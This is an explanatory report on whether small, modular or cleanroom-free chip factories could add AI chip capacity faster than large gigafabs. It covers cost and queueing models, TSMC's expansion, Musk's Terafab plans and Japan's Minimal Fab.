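# Small modular chip factories and other alternatives to the gigafab as routes to faster AI chip capacity

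## Chip factories and what counts as faster capacity

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The processors that train and run large AI models come from a handful of very large fabs, most of which belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. A fab this large costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. Engineers and companies have proposed complete production lines a small fraction of the size of these fabs, fabs built as modules in another factory, sealed machines that need no cleanroom, and new ways of printing the circuits. For AI, the main question is whether any of these alternatives could add chips sooner than another large fab would.

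The industry measures a fab's capacity by how many wafers it can start processing each month, known as wafer starts per month. In *Semiconductor Gigafab (Giga Fabrication Plant) Wiki*, Nenni (2025) traces the word "gigafab" to TSMC in the late 2000s and puts the threshold at 100,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimetres across. A small fab is a full production line that processes far fewer wafers, of any diameter.

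### How a wafer becomes chips

A wafer goes through the same short loop of steps repeatedly. First, a machine deposits a thin film on it, such as metal or an insulator. Another machine coats the film with resist, a material that changes chemically where light hits it. A machine called a scanner then prints a pattern into the resist, a step known as lithography. The scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The pattern on the mask is four times its final size, according to ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the scanner market, and the scanner's optics shrink it onto one small field of the wafer. The scanner then shifts the wafer and prints the next field, until copies of the pattern cover the wafer.

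A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the film wherever no resist protects it. At some layers the fab shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, a step called "ionization" in Li (2023), *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. The fab strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer, checks that the pattern has the right position and width, and sends the wafer back for another film. Early passes form the transistors, and later passes form the wiring above them. At the end a saw cuts the wafer into dies, the rectangles of silicon that each hold one chip. The share of dies that work is the yield.

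A current chip has up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and all of them must line up to within nanometres. Each layer takes many steps. SemiAnalysis, an analyst newsletter, describes a single wiring layer at Intel that took three exposures and more than 40 process steps, before Intel tried replacing the three exposures with one on a newer scanner. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* put the total for TSMC's 3-nanometre process at well over 1,000 steps. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a generation and no longer the size of anything on the chip.) That press estimate predates production, but nothing suggests that later generations need fewer steps.

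Printing a chip's finest layers requires an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only ASML sells. AnandTech counted 14 EUV layers in TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and SemiAnalysis counted about 25 in TSMC's first 3-nanometre process. A Korean press report, relayed by the market research firm TrendForce in *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024), puts Samsung's count at 20 for 3 nanometres and in the high twenties for 2. These are outside estimates, and they roughly agree.

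All this happens in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered, recirculated air, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. According to ASML, most chipmakers follow a standard that allows at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre of air and none larger. A clean modern hospital has about 10,000 dust particles in the same volume.

### Three kinds of speed

People who call a fab design "fast" can mean any of three things, and a design can be good at one and poor at the others.

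Throughput is the number of wafers that a tool or fab finishes per unit of time. Wafer starts per month roughly measures a fab's throughput once the fab runs at a steady rate.

Cycle time is how long one wafer takes from start to finish in a working fab. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) defines it as the sum of processing, waiting and transport time. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) analyses records from a fab where the average batch took 23.4 days. Only 20.2% of that time was processing that added value, and 28.8% was waiting in racks and queues. The rest presumably included transport, inspection and holds. A process that takes about 23 days is almost certainly much simpler than the one used to make an AI chip. ASML gives a figure of up to four months,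 though its wording ("from design to mass production") is loose. The timeline of TSMC's 3-nanometre process is also consistent with a cycle time of months. Production began in late 2022, but chief executive C.C. Wei had told investors to expect revenue only in the first quarter of 2023 because of the long cycle time, SemiAnalysis reported.

A shorter cycle time does not by itself mean more chips. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of three months holds 300,000 unfinished wafers. Halving the cycle time reduces that to 150,000, but the fab still finishes 100,000 a month. It does deliver each order sooner, and its engineers learn faster because they can sooner see how a change to an early step affects the finished wafer.

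Time to capacity runs from the decision to build a fab until it delivers good chips at its planned rate. Of the three speeds, it matters most for adding AI chips and is the slowest. On an April 2026 earnings call (TSMC, 2026), Wei estimated that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave five to seven years, but that includes developing a new process. A company that copies a process it already runs needs only the shorter time, while a newcomer with new machines also needs time for development.

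*The chip landscape*, an OECD paper, classes a fab as "in-production" from its first trial wafers, even though the fab may still be a year or more away from its planned production rate.

### What an AI accelerator needs

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Its makers sell it as a package that holds several pieces of silicon and takes three scarce inputs to produce.

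The first is leading-edge logic dies, which do the computing and are made on the most advanced processes in volume production. They tend to be very large. A scanner can print a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's account of TSMC's packaging plans. Nvidia's Rubin processor joins two dies of about that size, with 336 billion transistors in total. Dies this large are partly a choice. *The Nvidia versus AMD AI Chiplet Battle* (Hutcheson, 2025) describes Nvidia as designing for maximum performance, while its rival AMD holds costs down by packaging smaller dies together. So being limited to small fields would not by itself prevent a fab from making AI chips.

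High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic and consists of stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor. Rubin carries up to 288 gigabytes of it. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025.

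The remaining input is advanced packaging, which mounts logic and memory chips side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC does most of this work as well, under the name CoWoS.

A shortage of any one input limits accelerator production, and the scarce input has changed from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. A new logic fab of any design would therefore have added few accelerators that year. The designers could also get more logic wafers without a new fab by outbidding the makers of phone chips. Leading-edge logic now appears to be getting scarcer. By April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) listed 3- and 2-nanometre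 wafers as a bottleneck alongside packaging, and TSMC expected supply to stay very tight.

### Counting useful output

Wafer starts per month is a poor measure of AI chip capacity. The OECD points out that it ignores the type of chip, the yield and the size of the die. Analysts correct for wafer size by restating capacity as the number of standard wafers with the same total area. The OECD uses 200-millimetre wafers as its standard, but 300-millimetre equivalents are the unit that suits AI chips, and one 200-millimetre wafer counts as 0.44 of these. Even after this correction, a thousand standard wafers of power switches for cars count as the same capacity as a thousand of AI processors.

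A better measure is useful AI chip output: the number of working accelerators per month that a fab's wafers make possible. Epoch AI's *Methodology* contains the conversion from accelerators to wafers, and turned round it reads:

accelerators = wafers × (dies per wafer ÷ dies per accelerator) × die yield × packaging yield

Packaging yield also matters because a failed package wastes the good dies in it. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 60 dies near the size limit, enough for about 30 accelerators with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that die yields at advanced processes are between 50 and 85%, and lower for larger dies. Assuming yields of 65% for the dies and 98% for packaging (TSMC claims more than 98% for its current large packages), one wafer gives about 19 accelerators. A small fab finishing 1,000 such wafers a month would supply about 19,000 accelerators a month, provided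 that someone else supplied the memory and packaging.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply that the four big designers together used about 33,000 leading-edge wafers a month, about a third of one gigafab's capacity. Another thousand wafers a month would have increased that supply by 3%. An alternative design could therefore make a noticeable difference without matching a gigafab, but it would need to produce thousands of wafers a month or be built as a great many smaller units. The number of wafers needed is also rising as AI chips take a larger share of the total.

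A fab several generations behind can make chips that run AI models, but they need more silicon and more electricity for the same work. TSMC expects its A14 process, due in 2028, to use 25 to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed and to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. If an old process were three steps of that size behind a new one, its chips would need about 2.6 times the power and 1.7 times the area. Output from an old line should therefore count only for the share of a current accelerator's work that it can do. Most chips from old lines, such as sensors and power components, can't do any of that work and shouldn't count at all.

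### The question and the main views

The question is whether a different kind of factory, built and run by a highly automated industry, could deliver useful AI chip output sooner than large fabs.

How quickly fabs can be built matters for forecasts in which AI drives rapid industrial growth. In these forecasts, AI systems do much of the work of designing, building and running factories, including those that make more AI chips. The slowest part of this loop limits its speed, and that part may well be the fabs. Suppose the industry needed the chips from one round of fabs before it could build the next, and each round doubled capacity. Capacity would grow 19% a year if each round took four years, but would double every year if each took one.

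The constraint is looser than this in practice, because companies start new fabs before earlier ones are finished. TSMC alone is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan. A long time to capacity delays the response to new demand but does not cap growth if builders start enough fabs early. TSMC's packaging capacity grew quickly without any new kind of factory. According to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI, its CoWoS capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Packaging is much simpler than making leading-edge logic, though, so the example does not carry over directly to logic fabs.

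There are four views in the debate about what the alternatives can do. The first is that the way to get more AI chips is to build more large fabs, because cost per wafer keeps falling until a fab reaches a large minimum efficient size and because, as Wei put it, there are "no shortcuts". The second is that small fabs are useful, but only for prototypes and specialised chips that customers want in small numbers. The third comes from supporters of numbering up, which means adding capacity through many identical small units. They think fabs could be mass-produced, and that an automated industry could copy a small fab far faster than it could build a gigafab. The fourth is that the problem is lithography, and that much of what forces fabs to be large and slow to build would go away with a cheaper source of short-wavelength light or with maskless writing, which draws the pattern directly onto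 the wafer with electrons or light.

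## The case for large fabs

Most of a fab's cost is equipment and buildings, and the owner pays for them whether or not they are in use. IEEE Spectrum put the cost of a $5 billion fab, paid off over five years, at more than $3 million a day, and a leading-edge fab now costs several times as much. Supporters of large fabs argue that a bigger fab keeps its machines busier and spreads its shared costs over more wafers, and that its staff learn faster how to make working chips. They also think it delivers chips sooner. The scarcest machines are hard to make in larger numbers, so keeping each one busy matters, and a company that extends an existing site already has power, water, staff and a working process.

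### Machines come in whole numbers

A fab that needs only two-thirds of a scanner's capacity still has to buy a whole scanner. How much this matters depends on how many wafer starts a month one scanner can support. That is the number of wafer passes it can perform in a month, divided by the number of passes each wafer needs.

Take three kinds of machine, with round figures assumed for illustration:

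- An EUV scanner exposes 75,000 wafers a month. Each wafer needs 25 exposures, so one scanner supports 3,000 wafer starts. It costs $200 million.
- One type of etching machine processes 14,000 wafers a month. Each wafer needs it 40 times, so one machine supports 350 wafer starts. It costs $10 million.
- An ion implanter, which shoots charged atoms into the silicon, processes 60,000 wafers a month. Each wafer needs it twice, so one implanter supports 30,000 wafer starts. It also costs $10 million.

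| | 2,000 wafers a month | 20,000 wafers a month | 100,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners (idle capacity) | 1 (33%) | 7 (5%) | 34 (2%) |
| Etching machines (idle capacity) | 6 (5%) | 58 (1.5%) | 286 (0.1%) |
| Implanters (idle capacity) | 1 (93%) | 1 (33%) | 4 (17%) |
| Total price | $270 million | $1,990 million | $9,700 million |
| Cost per wafer over five years | $2,250 | $1,658 | $1,617 |

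Scaling a fab from 2,000 to 20,000 wafers a month cuts the cost of these machines per wafer by 26%. Scaling it further to 100,000 cuts that cost by only another 2.5%, because at 20,000 the expensive machines are already in use almost all the time.

The small fab in this example also has no spare scanner or implanter, so the line stops if either breaks down. Buying a second of each raises its cost to $4,000 per wafer. The 20,000-wafer fab needs only a second implanter, which adds about $8 per wafer.

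A real fab has dozens of machine types, and it uses many of them as rarely as it uses the implanter. With 50 such types instead of one, the cost per wafer becomes $6,333 in the small fab, $2,067 in the middle one and $1,943 in the largest. The small fab's cost is now about three times the middle one's, and the largest fab's advantage over the middle one grows to 6%.

Iwata and Wood (2000), in *Effect of fab scale, process diversity and setup on semiconductor wafer processing*, built a general cost model that includes this effect. They divided a fab's fixed costs into those that grow with its capacity and those that stay the same at any capacity. In simplified form, for a fab that runs full:

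cost per wafer = F ÷ Q + d + v

Here Q is the number of wafers a month, F is the monthly fixed cost that is the same for a fab of any size, d is the per-wafer share of fixed costs that grow in proportion to capacity, and v is the variable cost per wafer, such as chemicals. Only F ÷ Q falls as the fab grows. If F were $10 million a month, it would add $5,000 to the cost of each wafer at 2,000 wafers a month, $500 at 20,000 and $100 at 100,000.

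Iwata and Wood also found that a fab's minimum efficient size rises when it runs more diverse processes, because it then needs more types of equipment. Changing the mix of products a fab already makes affects the cost per wafer but not the minimum efficient size. A fab that made only AI processors could run a single process, which should give it a lower minimum efficient size than a fab that serves hundreds of customers. But a leading-edge process probably needs more types of equipment than an older one, which would raise the minimum efficient size.

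Idle EUV scanners also slow the growth of chip capacity, because ASML makes few of them. It shipped 48 in 2025, up from 44 the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. In the example above, 34 scanners in one large fab support 100,000 wafers a month. The same scanners support 68,000 if they are spread across 34 small fabs that each start 2,000. As long as the supply of scanners limits capacity, putting them in large fabs therefore yields more chips. A small fab sized to match one scanner exactly, at 3,000 wafers a month, would avoid the idle time, but it would have to stop production whenever its scanner was down.

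### Pooling identical machines

Wafers spend a lot of time queueing, and queues are shorter where several identical machines share the work. In the simplest queueing model, wafers arrive at random and processing times vary at random. The average wait at a single machine is then

wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average processing time

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 85% busy, a wafer waits 5.7 processing times. If two machines serve one queue and are each 85% busy, the wait falls to 2.6 processing times, and with four machines it falls to 1.1.

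A fab can instead use this gain to increase output. Four pooled machines can run 96% of the time before the wait returns to 5.7 processing times, so each one processes 13% more wafers than a lone machine with the same wait. Real machines need repairs and can't run that much, but pooling also helps with breakdowns. If each machine is out of order 10% of the time, independently of the others, a fab with only one such machine stops for a tenth of the time, while a fab with four loses all of them at once for only one hour in 10,000.

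Rose (2006), in *Economy of Scale Effects for Large Wafer Fabs*, tested pooling by simulating whole fabs. He used two standard test models, one with 265 machines in 83 groups and the other with 228 machines in 104 groups. He multiplied the machines and operators by two, four and eight, and raised the load by the same factor to keep the machines equally busy. At 85% utilisation, the average cycle time fell from 27.1 days to 17.8, 15.4 and 14.6 in the first model, and from 24.7 days to 18.3, 15.6 and 14.4 in the second.

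Some of the gain came from furnaces and other machines that process many wafers in one batch. A larger fab fills a batch sooner, and in the second model doubling the fab's size roughly halved the wait at these machines. Rose found only a small saving in setup time, partly because his simulated fab already had a rule for avoiding setups. He had expected a large one, since a big fab can leave each machine set up for one job.

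His results also show roughly where the gains level off. If his "units" are wafers, the two model fabs finish about 14,000 and 4,600 a month at their original sizes. The first had three-quarters of its total improvement by 28,000 wafers a month, and the second had almost 90% by about 18,500. The models have at most 355 steps per product, far fewer than a current leading-edge process, so the gains may level off at a higher volume today. Still, the simulations give a strong reason to prefer a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month to one that makes 2,000, and a weaker reason to prefer 100,000 to 20,000.

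### Shared utilities, engineers and yield learning

A fab also has costs outside its production line. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports a rare cost breakdown from TSMC's application for tax relief on a possible fab in Texas. Buildings and other real property account for $8.60 billion of the $22.6 billion total, and machinery and equipment account for the remaining $14.02 billion, or 62%. The share for machines that process wafers is smaller, because machinery and equipment also includes power, air handling, cleanroom, water and gas systems.

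Several production lines on one site can share a central utility plant, a water treatment works and a connection to the power grid. These facilities also tend to get cheaper per unit of capacity as they grow. For example, a pipe of twice the diameter carries at least four times the flow but needs only about twice the wall area.

The evidence that larger fabs need fewer staff per wafer is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's first fab in Arizona employs about 3,000 people for 20,000 wafers a month, including many managers whom later fabs on the site won't need to duplicate. If each further module of that size needed 1,500 people, as the outlet assumes for future fabs, five modules would need 9,000, or 90 per thousand monthly wafers instead of 150. But Intel's Fab 52, also in Arizona, has about 6,000 jobs for twice the capacity of TSMC's first fab, which is also 150 per thousand.

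Engineers can also raise yield faster at a fab that processes more wafers. Suppose they want to know whether a change to one step raises yield from 65% to 66%. With 60 dies on each wafer, they need roughly 600 wafers with the change and 600 without it to reliably tell a real gain from chance. Those 1,200 wafers are 60% of a month's production at a 2,000-wafer fab and about 1% at a 100,000-wafer fab. In practice engineers need fewer wafers than this, because test patterns and inspections reveal faults long before the chip is finished. The larger fab can still run many more experiments at once, and each improvement applies to more chips.

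For a company trying to add AI chips quickly, reaching high yield sooner may be the most valuable advantage of size. A fab that reaches 65% yield six months before another gets more good chips from the same machines during those months. But in principle, a group of small fabs could get the same advantage by running the same process and sharing data.

### How large a fab needs to be

Chip industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson doubted that ordinary economies of scale explain the largest fabs. In *Megafabs* (The Chip Insider, 2008), he looked at fabs that start 80,000 or more wafers a month and concluded that companies build them for "mostly managerial" reasons.

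A large fab has more spare capacity. Most fabs lose efficiency once they are more than 93% busy, he wrote, so a fab that can process 100,000 wafers a month has 7,000 in reserve, which its managers can use to meet a surge in orders without building anything. Broken machines and urgent batches also disrupt a large fab less. A company with fewer fabs needs fewer fab managers, asks its bankers for money less often and has fewer internal disputes. Engineers solve yield problems faster in one place, and they don't have to pass their solutions to another site, where people may resist outside ideas.

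According to Hutcheson, memory makers had another reason to build large fabs. Memory prices could fall by 5% a week, so a company that flooded the market early sold at higher prices and left its competitors to sell at lower ones. He added that megafabs might not have existed without government subsidies.

Several of these reasons are economies of scale. Pooling provides reserve capacity and tolerance of breakdowns, and solving yield problems faster is yield learning. Others, such as avoiding internal disputes, are about how companies organise themselves, and a highly automated industry might not need bigger fabs to avoid such problems. Hutcheson's argument weakens the claim that physics or engineering requires fabs of 100,000 wafers a month, but it doesn't support the case for a fab of 2,000. His strongest point about speed also favours large sites, because it relies on a company having empty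 cleanroom space where it can add machines in small steps, without the disruption of starting a new fab.

The sizes of the fabs that companies choose to build are indirect evidence of the minimum efficient size. When 300-millimetre wafers were new, a high-volume fab typically processed 20,000 to 30,000 wafers of 200 millimetres a month, according to Semiconductor Digest, equivalent to about 9,000 to 13,000 wafers of 300 millimetres. Today a leading-edge logic fab, or one phase of it, typically starts about 20,000 wafers a month and costs $25 billion to $35 billion, Tom's Hardware estimates. Intel's Fab 52 has a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. Memory fabs are much larger, usually between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month, and make fewer kinds of product with simpler processes.

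The standard unit for making AI processors is a module that processes about 20,000 wafers a month, and a gigafab is several of these modules built side by side. Tom's Hardware counts between 35 and 50 TSMC modules that use 300-millimetre wafers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million such wafers in 2025, an average of 25,000 to 36,000 a month per module. That average is somewhat too high because the total includes output from TSMC's fabs for smaller wafers.

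TSMC already adds capacity by repeating a unit, and each new unit can use the site's utilities, engineers and process. This complicates the case for modular fabs as an alternative to gigafabs. It also weakens the argument that only a giant fab is efficient, since the company with the most experience thinks 20,000 wafers a month is enough for one step of expansion. It is still unclear whether the repeated unit could be ten or a hundred times smaller.

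With today's machines, small fabs appear unable to make chips cheaply in volume. Tom's Hardware estimates that a 3-nanometre fab producing 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month needs 80 to 100 scanners of all kinds, plus hundreds each of etching and deposition machines. A fab a tenth of that size would have only a few scanners for each type of layer, and many of its other machines would be idle most of the time.

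The minimum efficient size estimated above depends on the machines available. Semiconductor Digest's *New processing concepts needed for short-run minifabs* (2000) argued that a redesigned production process could halve the cost of a small fab. A line handling 100 batches a month (2,500 wafers, at the usual 25 per batch) could then earn the same return on investment as a standard line handling 1,000 batches (25,000 wafers). This was a forecast about short runs of specialised chips, and fabs have mostly become larger since then.

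AI processors suit existing machines and fabs. IEEE Spectrum described a conventional view that a large fab needs products selling at least 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month to justify its size. The four biggest designers of AI chips together used several times that volume in 2025, for only a few designs.

### Terafab

The most extreme plan for a large fab is Terafab, a joint venture between Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, with Intel as a partner. Musk announced it in March 2026 as a $20 billion project near Austin, Texas. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, he argues that existing chipmakers won't expand fast enough for his companies. The building would house logic, memory and photomask production, as well as packaging and testing. His main argument for its size is that engineers could learn by making a chip, testing it, revising the design and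 trying again without sending anything to another site.

Terafab's goal is to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power. According to Tom's Hardware, the investment research firm Bernstein calculated that this would take about 25 million logic wafers a year if the chips resembled Nvidia's. TSMC made 15 million wafers in 2025, including those made on old processes. Tom's Hardware estimates that Terafab would need 126 logic modules, each making 20,000 wafers a month at a yield of 80%, and that the whole project would cost more than $4 trillion.

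Terafab's later plans are smaller but still very large. It has informally told equipment makers that it wants to produce a million wafers a month after 2032, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. About 700,000 of these would be memory wafers, roughly equal to Samsung's estimated capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The other 300,000 or so would be logic wafers. That is 3.6 million a year, or about 14% of the number needed for a terawatt under Bernstein's conversion.

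The sums announced for the project grew quickly. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, traces them from $20 billion in March to $25 billion in April, and then to $55 billion in a county application in May, with a possible total of $119 billion. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott gave a figure of more than $16.8 billion for the first phase. At $25 billion to $35 billion for each module of 20,000 wafers a month, these amounts would buy the following logic capacity:

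| Sum | Status | Logic wafers a month it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | Announced for the first phase | 10,000 to 13,000 |
| $55 billion | Initial investment in the county application | 31,000 to 44,000 |
| $119 billion | Possible total with later phases | 68,000 to 95,000 |

Even these capacities are overestimates, because the money also has to pay for memory and packaging. MBI Deep Dives' *Tesla's Terafab Dream* reports a first target of 100,000 wafer starts a month, and the largest sum would fall slightly short of paying for that. At the same rate, the capacity for 300,000 logic wafers a month planned for after 2032 would cost $375 billion to $525 billion.

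Much less money is firmly committed. Before SpaceX went public in June, it told investors that it had agreed only "a general framework" with Tesla (Electrek, 2026). It added that the two companies had yet to settle timelines and capital spending, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. In October, Musk said the companies still had to decide who would pay for what, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026). He expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on equipment by early 2028 and more than $100 billion in the long run.

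By December 2026 the project had only just moved beyond announcements. Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026) reports that Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, listed the first phase as the largest non-residential project to start in the United States in October. Local officials described an earlier stage. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives a construction period of 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028 and reports that the county was still reviewing permits.

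Musk nevertheless hopes for volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, though he put "big error bars" on that date, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV scanners, he thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but didn't answer directly. Unofficial sources expected the first scanner in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026).

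Terafab is a poor test of the case for large fabs. TSMC can expand quickly because it already has a working process and engineers who have run it, and Terafab has neither. Intel may fill some of that gap, since Terafab plans to use its 14A process, but Intel's exact role remains unclear. TSMC has also discussed using Terafab's capacity, but Wei said TSMC would have to run any such fab itself, and Musk insists that his own companies will build and operate the plant. Porter's *Terrafab plant will 'make chips better than anyone', says Elon Musk* reports that Musk admitted in October that he had "no idea how to make microchips" but predicted that his companies would work it out.

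They plan to start with a small fab. Tesla is building a research fab at its car factory in Austin for roughly $3 billion, with a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). If that means 3,000 wafers, the fab would cost $1 million per monthly wafer of capacity, compared with $1.25 million to $1.75 million for a standard leading-edge module. The lower figure is weak evidence against the economies of scale described above, because Musk's figures were loose and a research fab can share an existing campus and do without much of the spare equipment that volume production needs. Tesla will use the fab to try out new ways of making chips, and Musk hopes it will produce its first working test chip, a simple memory circuit, in May or June 2027.

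## Small fabs for low-volume work: Japan's Minimal Fab

Tesla plans to run experiments in its research fab and make chips in volume elsewhere. Some supporters of small fabs recommend the same split for the whole industry, with small lines kept for prototypes, training and speciality parts.

The most developed example is Minimal Fab, a Japanese system that makes chips on wafers only half an inch (12.5 millimetres) across. It came from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a state-backed research institute. AIST's *Minimal Fab* presents the system as a remedy for the high cost of trial runs and low-volume production. In *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, Yokogawa, which sells the system, recommends it for the same work and for training engineers.

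### From an idea at AIST to a product

Shiro Hara, a researcher at AIST, wanted to close a gap between research and production. A laboratory could make a new device on a small piece of silicon, but a company then had to pay for production machines and a cleanroom before it could sell any. Hara told the Russian trade journal Nanoindustry that in the 1990s he had worked out a way to move wafers in sealed containers. AIST gave him ¥300 million in 2004 to develop a small production system.

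原 (Hara), 池田 and colleagues (2018) explained how they chose the Minimal Fab's size in *デバイスを一つ一つ製造する超小型半導体生産システム･ミニマルファブの開発と今後の展望*. They estimated that a conventional fab has about 1,000 kinds of product in progress on any day. They thought one kind a day would be ideal for users, so they aimed for a fab a thousandth of the size. They also wanted production wafers to be as small as a researcher's samples, so that a device could go from the laboratory to production on the same machines.

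Japan's economy ministry, METI, paid for a national development project from fiscal 2012 to 2014. Chips that sell in small quantities make up about half of world demand, according to METI's *革新的製造プロセス技術開発（ミニマルファブ）技術評価結果報告書* (2016). Fabs make them with the same production systems as memory and other mass products, which the ministry considered a waste of energy and capital. The consortium that built the tools grew to 31 large corporations and more than 140 smaller firms, by Nanoindustry's count.

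Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment, joined early and sent engineers to AIST for several years to learn the machines. It opened a laboratory for customers in Tokyo in 2016. SemiMedia (2020) reported that by August 2020 Yokogawa was selling complete systems starting at $5.8 million.

### How the machine works

Every tool has the same housing, 294 millimetres wide, 450 deep and 1,440 high, and performs one kind of step. Hara told Nanoindustry that lithography takes five tools and that a line of about 25 can make transistors. A line of about 30 can make microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), which are tiny mechanical parts such as motion sensors, and a versatile commercial line has about 50. The tools need electricity, nitrogen, compressed air and an exhaust pipe, and store their own chemicals in replaceable containers.

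The line processes wafers one at a time. Each wafer travels in a sealed container called a shuttle, which docks with a small chamber on the front of each tool. Room air never reaches the wafer, so the building doesn't need a cleanroom.

The standard exposure tool uses no photomask. It shines light on an array of tiny mirrors, like the one in a digital projector, and a computer tilts each mirror to send its light either onto the resist or away from it. A designer can change a circuit by editing a file, without waiting for new masks.

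The mirror tool can print features down to about 500 nanometres, and its developers planned to reach 350, according to Nanoindustry. Other tools print finer patterns. One that draws with an electron beam had reached 200 nanometres, with a goal of 100, but took two to three hours per wafer, according to a 2021 market survey for the ministry (METI), *ミニマルファブ等の事業化に向けた市場ニーズ調査及び販路開拓等支援事業*. A later project funded by NEDO, Japan's public agency for industrial research, built a tool that presses the pattern into the resist with a mould. It also reached 200 nanometres, according to NEDO's *多品種少量生産に適した小型で省エネ・省材料の半導体デバイス製造ファブの実用化開発*, but it loses the advantage of needing no preparation, because the mould has to be made before printing.

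### What it has made

In 2012 the developers made a cantilever, a microscopic silicon beam, using conventional machines for some steps. A year later they made a transistor entirely on Minimal Fab tools. In 2015, in an exhibition hall at the SEMICON Japan trade show, they made CMOS circuits, which pair two complementary types of transistor and are the basis of nearly all digital chips.

The best-known result is a circuit for Japan's space agency, JAXA. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) reports a chip with about 1,000 transistors, including a shift register that stores four bits. One JAXA circuit designer ran the whole line himself. In 2021, Yokogawa made a circuit with roughly 1,000 transistors for JAXA in its own laboratory and confirmed that they all worked.

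These chips are very simple by current standards. Nvidia's Rubin processor has about 336 million times as many transistors as JAXA's circuit. JAXA used an AIST process called Technology 2018, and the test transistors that 原 and colleagues measured in that process had gates 10 micrometres long. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had features about that size and more than twice as many transistors as JAXA's circuit.

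Progress since then has been slower than planned. The 2018 roadmap of 原 and colleagues included ten production lines for ten kinds of integrated circuit by 2023. In *Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp* (2024), Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues reported operational amplifiers and a working circuit of about 1,000 logic gates, several times larger than JAXA's, but still described the system as at the prototype stage. JSAP's *13.4 Si系プロセス・Si系薄膜・MEMS・装置技術* (2024), a conference programme, shows that researchers were still studying how much devices varied from wafer to wafer and how to use the ion implanter.

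Customers have also found the tools unreliable for production. Kyowa, a Japanese maker of strain gauges, spent a year testing them at AIST and told METI's surveyors that even the best scored no more than 60 out of 100 as production equipment. It needed a 200-kiloelectronvolt implanter, but Minimal Fab's reached only 30. Kyowa still rated the tools good enough for prototypes and bought several. The NEDO project, in which Kyowa took part, later reported yields of 86% for MEMS devices and 100% for one type of transistor. Those yields are good, but they are little guide to processor yields, because billions of transistors have to work on the same processor die.

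### A thousandth of the price

Supporters often say that Minimal Fab costs a thousandth as much as a conventional fab. Hara, for example, compares a ¥500 million line with a ¥500 billion fab. But he designed the line to be about a thousandth of the size, so the ratio mostly reflects its smaller size and doesn't show that it makes chips more cheaply.

Yokogawa's *Minimal Fab Solution* applies the same ratio to a different baseline, fabs that cost tens of billions of yen. A thousandth of that would be tens of millions of yen, roughly the price of one tool. Elsewhere Yokogawa puts the initial investment at a few hundred million to several billion yen, which is closer to a hundredth or a tenth of its baseline. Hara told Nanoindustry that his machines were about 100 times cheaper than conventional ones and that the difference could grow to 1,000 times once companies produced them in series.

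For a customer who needs few chips, the total price matters more than the price per chip. Conventional fabs usually process wafers in batches of 25. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for more than 6,000 chips of 10 square millimetres, so one batch produces over 150,000. A company that repairs an old machine may need only 100 a year. Logic Research, a Japanese chip design company, told METI's surveyors that such customers can end up with several decades' worth of stock. Customers can share a wafer to reduce the cost, but they receive loose chips and can't test packaging methods that need a whole wafer.

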